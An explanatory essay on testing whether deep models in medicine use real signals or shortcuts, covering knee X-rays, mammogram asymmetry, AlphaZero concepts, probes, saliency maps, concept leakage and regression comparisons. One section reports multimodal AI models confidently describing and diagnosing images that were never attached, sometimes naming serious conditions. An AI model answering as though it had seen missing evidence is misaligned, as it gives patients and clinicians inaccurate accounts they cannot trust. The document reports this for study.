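The researchers used data on 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study with five recruitment sites. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays to predict each patient's own pain score rather than a radiologist's grade. In 1,295 held-out patients, the network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade.

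They then measured how much the gaps in pain between groups shrank when they compared patients with the same grade or the same network score. Pain is scored on a 100-point scale.

| Gap between | Before adjustment | Same grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| People without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

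The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's score for 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 56%.

A weak baseline could explain the network's advantage, since the grade has only five levels while the network's score is continuous. But the score still explained 15% of the variation in pain when the team cut it into five levels of the same sizes as the grade's. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, such as bony spurs and narrowing of the joint, together explained 73% of the variation in the score, which means that much of the score reflects known signs of disease. Adjusting for them did not weaken the link between the score and pain, which suggests that the network had also found something radiologists don't record.

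The network's score predicted pain better than the grade did even within each racial group, so the obvious shortcut, detecting race, can't fully explain its advantage. In the test data, 16% of patients were Black, and 58% of their observations showed severe pain, compared with 38% overall. A model that detected only race would therefore have an AUC of about 0.57 for severe pain.

This check doesn't fully settle what the 43% means. A score that combined real damage with a clue to race would also predict pain within each group, and the clue would shrink the racial gap further. In a more informative experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the racial gap by about 20%, which is 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9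 times as much as the grade. The team attributes the difference to the diverse networks because they were trained on more kinds of knee damage. Some of the difference could also come from race as a clue, but the 20% is hard to explain that way.

A later study shows that these X-rays contain other clues. According to Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the study, networks could use X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to "predict" whether people avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (AUC 0.73). Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

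The knee pain team had already adjusted for many such clues, including the recruitment site, the visit, age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. After the adjustment, the weight on the network's score in predicting pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77 but remained highly significant. The team also trained networks on four of the five sites and tested them on the fifth. On average, these networks explained 13% of the variation in pain and 31% of the racial gap, compared with 10% and 7% for the grade.

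These results make a hospital shortcut unlikely, but all five sites belonged to one study with a common protocol, and the team said its findings still needed testing in other populations. Heatmaps highlighted the joint and its surroundings, but the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network used, and those features are still unidentified. Identifying them matters for treatment because doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with a high grade. If the network's score replaced the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether the extra operations would relieve pain.

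### Mirai and the difference between two breasts

Mirai, a model that American researchers published in 2021, uses a woman's mammograms to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. It was later tested at seven hospital systems in five countries, including the hospital system that had supplied its training data, and scored between 0.75 and 0.84 on a version of the AUC that accounts for the time of diagnosis. Few models in this field have passed such a broad test, but Mirai's design did not show which signals in the mammograms its predictions relied on.

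In 2024, Donnelly and colleagues published AsymMirai, a simpler model built on the idea that cancer risk shows up as a difference between the left and right breasts. It keeps the early layers of Mirai, which convert each image into a grid of features, and replaces the rest with a comparison. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that builds on AsymMirai, sets out the calculation. The model flips the right breast's grid $R$ so that it lines up with the left breast's grid $L$, then measures the difference at each position $(h, w)$ across all the features $c$:

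$$D(h,w) = \sqrt{\sum_c \left(L_{c,h,w} - R^{\text{flipped}}_{c,h,w}\right)^2}$$

If three features have the values 6, 2 and 9 at one position on the left and 3, 2 and 5 at the matching position on the right, the difference is √(9 + 0 + 16), or 5. The model finds the position with the largest difference and bases the risk score on that difference, so a doctor can see which patch of tissue raised the score.

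AsymMirai predicted cancer within one year with an AUC of 0.79 on mammograms from Emory University's hospitals, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. AsymMirai therefore kept 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 76% at five.

Radiologists already looked for asymmetry. *DisAsymNet* (2023) notes that they routinely compare the two breasts and have a standard term for it. *STA-Risk* (2025) cites earlier work that linked simple measurements, such as a difference in density between the breasts, to short-term risk. Much of what seems new in Mirai's predictions could therefore come from measuring a familiar sign more precisely.

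But this doesn't prove that Mirai relies on asymmetry. The correlation between the two models' predictions was only about 0.68, so they often disagreed about individual women. As with Breiman's two statisticians, models can be similarly accurate for different reasons. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a version of AsymMirai trained partly to predict cancer outcomes and partly to copy Mirai's five-year scores. This is a more direct way to test how much of Mirai can be reproduced by comparing the two breasts.

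The name "asymmetry" is also incomplete, because it describes only the comparison. The features being compared come from a neural network and could include textures that radiologists have no word for. Radiologists can therefore largely say where to look for the signal, but are less able to say what differs there.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

In chess, the rules determine who won, and there are no hospitals, scanners or treatment decisions involved. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The main rival explanation for its superiority is that it can examine far more continuations than a person can.

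In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people could learn. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, a weighted combination that is higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along weaker alternatives. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves.

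The team then kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples and use to choose better moves. To test whether each concept was new, they tried to rebuild it from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and again from patterns in the same number of AlphaZero's positions. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

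Four grandmasters, all among the world's strongest players, attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published percentages imply these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

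Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so they may have improved partly by getting used to its style. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing the solutions. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. The study is encouraging evidence that people can learn these ideas, but it is small.

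In one example, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew how to provoke such weaknesses, but they consider the planned queen sacrifice potentially new because it breaks the usual rule against giving up a queen for less valuable pieces. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

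The grandmasters described some moves as "something new" and "not natural", but most of the ideas recombine concepts that chess players already have. Schut and colleagues count such recombinations as superhuman knowledge, along with knowledge that people lack altogether. The ideas remain largely unnamed because the grandmasters learned them from examples, without a term or a rule.

### Not yet named or not nameable

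If people can name a signal after studying it, it was never beyond human concepts. The words needed to describe the retina's sex differences existed before 2017, but people had not discovered that men's vessels branch slightly more. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals took years to master. In an earlier experiment, psychologists explained one simple distinguishing feature to beginners, who soon did as well as the professionals.

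Defenders of deep models can reply that this is why the models are valuable, since a concept can be easy to understand and still very hard to find without help. Ophthalmologists had looked at retinas for generations without noticing the difference, and might never have looked for it if a network had not detected it.

The claim that some signals can't be named at all is much stronger and difficult to test. Naming a signal refutes the claim for that signal, but failing to name one may only mean that researchers haven't looked hard enough. The chess study can't settle the question either, because its filter discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn. It shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much they can't learn.

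The most plausible reason a signal would be hard to name is that it consists of many weak cues. By the formula used for the retina, reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take about 79 independent features, each as strong as the best of the five that Delavari and colleagues confirmed. A person could understand each feature but not weigh all 79 at a glance. A computer could still measure them and add them up in a logistic regression, so even this signal would be unreadable only because the list is long.

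Naming a signal can also give a false sense of understanding. To show that the name captures the signal, researchers have to measure the named feature separately and check how much of the deep model's accuracy it recovers on the same patients. AsymMirai comes within 0.05 of Mirai on this test, although it uses Mirai's early layers. The hand-measured retinal features reached 0.78 and the large network 0.97, but on different people, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much of the signal remains unnamed. Some newer models build this comparison into their design by separating named concepts from the rest of the signal.

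## Tests that separate a shortcut from a real signal

Matching can expose a shortcut only if somebody recorded it, and an external test can miss one that exists at every hospital. Researchers therefore also test the model itself, though each test shows less than people often assume. They remove the evidence from the input and measure the remaining accuracy, search the network's activations for information about the scanner, or retrain the network so that a suspected cue no longer helps.

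### Taking the evidence away

If a model still predicts well without the evidence the task is about, other information can support that level of accuracy. Maguolo and Nanni tested for this by hiding the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images altogether and tested leading models of late 2025 that accept both images and text, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude.

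The team first asked the models 200 questions about images it never attached, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans and photographs, it named a disease more often than it called the image normal. Heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses, so a failed upload could lead to a false diagnosis of a serious condition.

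The team then gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable to this. This ratio somewhat overstates how much the models can do from the text alone, because random guessing gets some answers right. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, a ratio of 71%. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, so the model kept 57% of its advantage over guessing.

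In the most extreme case, the team trained a small language model that can't process images. Its training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest collection of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model that received the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The wording of the questions therefore predicted the answers better than radiologists did from the images, and a fluent explanation was no evidence that a model had used the image.

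Developers often check a benchmark by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the image was left out without saying so, so the usual check underestimates how well a model can answer from the text alone. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests that it had learned benchmark-specific patterns.

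To get a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
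| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The share of questions removed overstates how many can be answered without the images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions by luck, and the procedure would discard all of those. Removing these questions also makes the remaining set unusually hard. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the cleaned set, because only questions it had got wrong would remain. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing on MicroVQA. The team therefore uses the cleaned scores only to compare these three models.

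Removing the evidence also can't establish how a model answers when the evidence is present. A model might guess an answer from the text when the image is missing, but use the image to reach the same answer when it is provided. Asadi and colleagues show that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model uses images, though they don't claim that the models never do.

### Two ways to answer without looking

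A follow-up in June 2026 suggested that these blind answers have two different causes. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that a model sometimes works out the answer from the text alone, and at other times forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To distinguish them, they measured how much the question $Q$ raises the model's probability of the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$ such as "What is the answer?":

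$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

If the question raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the index is log 2, or about 0.69. The second column of the table gives the average for Ovis2.5, a small open model. For the third column, another AI model judged whether a person would need the image to answer the questions that had produced blind answers.

| Benchmark | Average index | Questions that need the image |
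|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1.20 | 58% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.30 | 50% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | −0.41 | 98% |

On VQA-RAD, the text made the right answer less likely and nearly all the questions needed the image, yet the models still answered as though they had seen one. The team infers that false images are the main cause there. If so, rewriting questions to remove textual clues would help with the other two benchmarks but do little for this one.

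The evidence for the split is weak. The benchmarks also differ in format, since VQA-RAD has short free answers and the others are multiple choice, and the team calls the two causes a hypothesis. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) takes a more direct approach by training models to decline when the image is missing. Most of the remaining failures are cases where a valid image and a wrong one are hard to tell apart.

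### Present in the network or used by it

Ben-Levi and colleagues also examined the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something, such as which scanner took an image, from a network's internal numbers. Many of the results on hospital signatures came from probes. These results show that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to make its predictions.

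In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained one network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on X-rays in which nearly all the women had the condition and nearly all the men did not. They trained another on X-rays in which men and women had it equally often. The first network did much worse on patients who broke the pattern, which suggests that it relied on sex. But a probe could predict sex from either network about equally well, with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased one and 0.909 for the balanced one, so the two networks would have seemed equally suspect if judged by the probe alone.

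*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tries to measure use instead. A network's last layer gives each internal number a weight, and those weights together form a direction, the one in which the network's confidence in a diagnosis rises fastest. The researchers freeze the rest of the network, train a second last layer to predict the scanner, and compare the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

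$$\cos(w_{\text{task}}, w_{\text{scanner}}) = \frac{w_{\text{task}} \cdot w_{\text{scanner}}}{\lVert w_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{scanner}}\rVert}$$

If the weights are (3, 4, 0) for predicting the diagnosis and (0, 0, 5) for predicting the scanner, the two predictions depend on different numbers and the cosine between the weights is 0. If the scanner weights are (4, 3, 0) instead, the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the same numbers that identify the scanner also determine the predicted diagnosis.

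The team applied this to a network that recognises whether a prenatal ultrasound shows the head, abdomen, thigh bone or chest. A probe could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.914, but the two sets of weights were barely aligned. The researchers then planted a shortcut by discarding images until most of the remaining ones for each body part came from a single scanner. The alignment rose, as expected if the method works, and stayed near zero in a control dataset where every scanner supplied 300 images of each body part. In a second network, which predicts premature birth, the weights aligned with the length of the cervix, a known risk factor, and hardly at all with the scanner.

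A cosine near zero does not prove that a network ignores the scanner. Suppose the last layer has two inputs that vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1. The diagnosis has weights of (1, 1) and the scanner has weights of (1, −1), so the cosine between them is 0. But the first input dominates both sums, so the two outputs have a correlation of 0.8. The method also covers only the last layer and only labeled cues. Changing the image gives stronger evidence. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality tokens between X-rays, the predictions changed.

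### What saliency maps miss

Saliency maps seem to let people find a shortcut without suspecting a particular one in advance, because anyone can look at what the maps highlight. They worked well enough in the COVID-19 study, where the highlighted tokens and arrows were easy to recognise. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they also work when nobody knows what to look for.

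The team planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of predictions to the category paired with it. In control networks, fewer than 10% changed.

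The researchers compared four kinds of saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays that showed the tag, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the network relied on the tag and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it didn't, so a map can easily highlight a tag that the network doesn't use. On X-rays without a tag, the maps didn't reveal that the network's predictions would go wrong once a tag appeared. None of the four kinds reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

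They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted shortcut:

| What people saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
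| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people a little more cautious, but without a warning, people did not reject the faulty classifiers. Even with a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject them. Those scores require someone to name the shortcut and collect examples of it beforehand.

Another 2022 paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputes part of this. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut and argues that some explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. But finding a difference between two models is easier than judging one model alone, and a hospital that has bought a single network has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

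Achara and colleagues build such a comparison on purpose. Their method, OSCAR, uses three networks: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected trait, such as sex. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and takes the median rank across all the test images. It then measures how closely the examined network (T) agrees with the trait network (S), after allowing for what both share with the balanced one (B):

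$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Each $r$ is the correlation between two rankings. With correlations of 0.8 between T and S, 0.5 between T and B, and 0.4 between S and B, the result is 0.6 / 0.79, or 0.76.

When the team planted strong shortcuts in photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, OSCAR's results were between 0.76 and 0.97. For chest X-rays, they fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced. Because OSCAR compares whole rankings, nobody has to recognise the cue in the image, which is an advance for traits such as sex that a doctor can't easily see in a brain scan. It still needs labels for the suspected trait, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody thought of. Two networks can also rely on the same region for different reasons. For example, the bottom of the lungs on a chest X-ray can show both fluid and the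 shadow of breast tissue.

### Named concepts plus a remainder

Instead of inspecting a finished network, researchers can build one that keeps its named and unnamed evidence apart. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people have chosen, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and then predicts the outcome from those scores alone. It usually loses some accuracy, because the list of concepts is rarely complete. Many newer models therefore add a sidechannel, a second route that carries any other information from the image to the prediction. In the simplest version, the prediction is a logistic regression on the concepts plus a free remainder:

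$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + \sum_k w_k\,c_k(x) + r(x)$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the score for concept $k$ in image $x$, and $r(x)$ is a number that a neural network computes with no restriction on what it means. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that the various designs all fit one general formula, where $c$ stands for the concepts and $z$ for whatever the sidechannel carries:

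$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,\,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z)$$

To measure the remainder, they switch it off by replacing $p(z \mid x)$ with its average over the training images, so it no longer depends on the image. Their score is the share of the model's decisions that stay the same. If 880 of 1,000 decisions don't change, the score is 0.88. With 1,000 images, their formula gives a margin of error of about four percentage points (their example gives two, which is too small). The drop in AUC is more useful for a question about a residual. If a model scores 0.78 with the remainder on and 0.71 with it off, 0.07 of that model's AUC depends on something other than the listed concepts.

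That drop does not necessarily mean the sidechannel carries information the concepts lack. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the sidechannel even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. They trained a model to predict whether people in celebrity photographs looked young. Penalising it for using the sidechannel lowered its accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% and shifted the largest weights to concepts such as grey hair. The original model had been getting information from the sidechannel that the named concepts could supply almost as well.

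A remainder can also make up for a formula that is too simple. Suppose an outcome occurs when either of two named findings is present, but not when both are. No weighted sum of the two findings can express that rule, so the network computes the combination in the sidechannel. The remainder would disappear if someone added the combination to the formula, so the problem is again a weak baseline.

### How concepts absorb the rest

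The remainder can also be too small, because a network can encode other information in the decimals of a concept score, which is usually a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call this concept leakage. It is different from leakage of test data or of future events.

Suppose a model scores knees for bone spurs. It gives knees with spurs 0.95 on scanner B and 0.90 on scanner A, and knees without spurs 0.10 on scanner B and 0.05 on scanner A. With a cut-off of 0.5, it identifies spurs correctly every time. Suppose also that 60% of painful knees and 40% of painless ones have spurs, and that 80% of painful knees and 20% of painless ones go to scanner B, whether or not they have spurs. True spur status would predict pain with an AUC of 0.60. The model's spur score predicts it with an AUC of 0.74, and someone reading the formula would credit all of that to bone spurs.

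Formally, a concept leaks information about the outcome when the model's score $\hat{C}_i$ carries more information about the outcome $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a practical check that compares how well two simple classifiers predict the outcome, one trained on the true concept labels and the other on the model's scores. The check starts with the concepts least related to the outcome, because good predictions from irrelevant concepts are the clearest sign of a leak.

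The most reliable remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and train the second half of the model separately on the true labels. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this reduces performance because the two halves can no longer adapt to each other.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A concept list is complete only if the image adds nothing about the outcome once the concepts are known, which almost never happens in practice. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales has to get that information another way or do badly. The paper shows that a model can use such information and still respond properly when an expert corrects one of its concepts, if its training prepares it for those corrections.

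That is a reasonable case for tolerating leakage in a working model. But leakage obscures where the accuracy comes from, because it credits named information with the contribution of unnamed information, possibly including a shortcut. The rounded scores are better for tracing the source of the accuracy, even though the model that uses them is worse. Even a perfectly clean split would only measure the unnamed part without identifying it, and that part could be the texture of the bone or the make of the scanner.

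### Training the shortcut away

Researchers can test for a suspected shortcut by training a network so that using the shortcut doesn't improve its performance in training, then measuring its accuracy. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this. In one experiment, networks learned to detect pleural effusion from images in which the patient's sex, the shortcut, matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. The team tested each network on ordinary patients and on a reversed set in which sex indicated the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time.

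The simplest method, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations more often, so that sex no longer predicts the disease. Another trains the network against a second one that tries to detect sex in its internal numbers. The remaining methods split those numbers into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for sex, and penalise any dependence $D$ between them:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

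A larger $\lambda$ enforces a stricter separation. The methods differ mainly in how they measure dependence. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier could still correctly predict a patient's sex from the part of the network meant for the disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | AUC, ordinary patients | AUC, reversed | Sex still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
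| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Opposing network | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

Rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement and took two minutes to train, compared with 52 for the mutual information method. Sex was still fairly easy to read from the network after rebalancing, but performance barely dropped when sex became misleading. This is another case where information is present in a network but mostly unused. The last method did worse on ordinary patients than no correction at all.

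Each of these results covers only one known shortcut. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another cue when it can no longer use the first. For example, a network that can no longer detect the scanner might use the patient's position instead, and its accuracy would hold up even though it still relied on a shortcut.

A more basic objection appears in the title of Khani and Liang's 2020 paper, "Removing spurious features can hurt accuracy and affect groups disproportionately". A trait can be a shortcut and still be necessary for interpreting the evidence. Women's hearts are smaller on average, so a heart of a given width may be normal in a large man and enlarged in a small woman. A network that has lost all information about sex and body size would have to apply one standard to both, and would miss more enlarged hearts in women. Similarly, deleting site information made Rahbar's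 brain scan model worse at outlining brain structures.

A fall in accuracy after such training is therefore ambiguous, because the network may have lost either a shortcut or real evidence that was hard to separate from one. The result is easier to interpret if accuracy holds up on patients for whom the cue is useless, since the network evidently didn't need that cue.

### The tests in order

The order of the tests matters because the easy ones can make the laborious ones unnecessary. Suppose a network uses wrist X-rays to predict who will break a hip within ten years. Its AUC is 0.82, and a checklist of age, sex, weight, smoking and osteoporosis reaches 0.70, so the residual is 0.12. The numbers in this example are invented.

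1. **Check for chance and leakage.** Some patients have one X-ray in the training data and another in the test data. Without them, the network scores 0.81 and the checklist still scores 0.70. The residual is 0.11, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.14, so chance can't explain it.

2. **Improve the baseline.** The researchers replace the yes-or-no entry for osteoporosis with the measured bone density, and add steroid use and recent falls. The baseline rises to 0.75 and the residual shrinks to 0.06. If it had vanished, they could have stopped here.

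3. **Take the evidence away.** They black out the bones and train a new network on what is left. It scores 0.64, so the edges of the image contain clues to who will break a hip. This doesn't yet show that the original network uses them.

4. **Test whether the network uses those clues.** A probe and a set of saliency maps point to the scanner and to a marker that one clinic adds. The researchers swap the marker between images, and the predictions change. They then match patients on scanner, clinic and urgency. On the matched patients, the network scores 0.76 and the baseline 0.74, a residual of 0.02.

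5. **Retrain without the shortcut.** They rebalance the training data so that fractures are equally common on every scanner and at every clinic. The new network scores 0.78 on the matched patients, and the residual rises to 0.04. The old network had apparently neglected the bones because the scanner was easier to learn.

6. **Go elsewhere.** At a hospital with different machines and different habits of referral, the new network scores 0.77 and the baseline 0.73. The residual is still 0.04. A fall would have sent the researchers back to step 4 to look for another cue.

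7. **Measure what the network adds.** A doctor at that hospital already has the baseline facts, so the researchers put those facts and the network's score into one regression. It reaches 0.79, or 0.06 more than the facts alone. The gain is larger than the residual because the network and the facts make different mistakes.

8. **Try to name it.** Radiologists suggest two features, the thickness of the bone's outer layer and the coarseness of its grain. The researchers measure both with separate software, so that nothing can leak in through the network's own scores, and add them to the baseline. It rises from 0.73 to 0.77. Of the 0.06 that the network added, 0.04 now has a name.

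The other 0.02 might come from a second pattern in the bone or a cue that nobody recorded. If the new hospital supplied only 150 fractures, the 0.02 might also be due to chance, and the researchers would need more patients before it was worth looking for a cause.

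## How often extra accuracy survives scrutiny

At the new hospital, the invented wrist X-ray network led its baseline by 0.04, a third of its original 0.12 lead. It's hard to say how typical that would be, because few studies of real models report the lead over a good baseline both before and after such tests. The evidence is best for tables of recorded facts, such as ages, diagnoses and test results, where researchers have compared complex and simple models hundreds of times. It is much more limited for raw images and sound, where deep models may have more to gain.

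### Tables of recorded facts

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, gives typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.84 to 0.88 for deep models on tabular data. The gap is about 0.07, but the scores come from studies with different diseases, patients and inputs. According to the review, such comparisons can't isolate the effect of the model.

A fairer method is to compare both kinds of model on the same patients. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that did this. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 inputs, and together the studies gave 282 comparisons between logistic regression and a machine learning model.

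The reviewers checked each comparison for five problems. One was a biased or unclear test procedure. The other four were differences in how the researchers treated the two models: giving them different inputs, using the data to select inputs for only one, handling measurements such as age differently, or correcting for a rare outcome in only one. A comparison counted as low risk only if it clearly had none of these.

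In the 145 low-risk comparisons, the average difference was 0.00. In the other 137, machine learning led by 0.34. These figures are on the logit scale, which stretches differences near the top of the AUC range:

$$\text{logit(AUC)} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}$$

Adding 0.34 on this scale multiplies AUC / (1 − AUC) by 1.4. If the regression's AUC is 0.75, the ratio rises from 3 to 4.2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.81. In the high-risk comparisons, machine learning therefore led by about 0.06 at that level. If the regression's AUC were 0.90, the lead would be only about 0.03.

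The low-risk average has a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18, so for a regression at 0.75, machine learning could be anywhere from about 0.04 worse to 0.03 better on average. The contrast between the two groups also doesn't prove that the flaws caused the lead of 0.34, because the studies may have differed in other ways, and the reviewers treated unclear reporting as high risk.

Few of the models were deep. Decision trees and random forests were the most common, and of the 26 studies with neural networks, only three clearly used more than one hidden layer. The review also left out images, signals and other data with very many inputs. But many of the regressions could probably have been better. Only seven of the 71 studies reported checking whether a regression should fit a curve rather than a straight line to some measurement, as it might if both low and high blood pressure were dangerous.

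In the review's 23 comparisons with more than 100 inputs, all at high risk of bias, the median difference in AUC was −0.005. This is weak evidence against the claim, often made by supporters of machine learning, that its advantage appears when there are many inputs.

### More patients and newer models

Another possible defence of complex models is that they need more data than most clinical studies have. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many outcome events per input as logistic regression to perform stably. They add that clinical tables tend to be noisy and to have few inputs, with roughly linear relationships to the outcome, which leaves a flexible model little extra to learn.

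In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, Axelsson, Litsne and colleagues (2026) used Swedish national registers to follow 3,542,647 people aged 50 or over, of whom 142,327 broke a hip. They started with 139,980 candidate inputs covering diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures, income and family circumstances, and kept the 2,500 most useful.

Their main interpretable baseline was a Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event. It multiplies a risk shared by everyone, $h_0(t)$, by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of the person's facts. DeepSurv, the deep model, replaces the weighted sum with the output $g(x)$ of a neural network:

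$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k} \ \text{(Cox)}, \qquad h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{g(x)} \ \text{(DeepSurv)}$$

For example, the network can learn that a drug is dangerous only for people over 80, while the Cox model can do so only if someone adds the combination of drug and age as an input.

For fractures within a year, DeepSurv had an AUC of 0.89 with 2,500 inputs and 0.88 with 35. The Cox models, with 35 or 400 inputs, reached about 0.87. DeepSurv's largest advantage was therefore about 0.02, and some of that may come from the extra inputs rather than the network's flexibility. The test set had 354,261 people, so a lack of data can't explain why the gap is so small.

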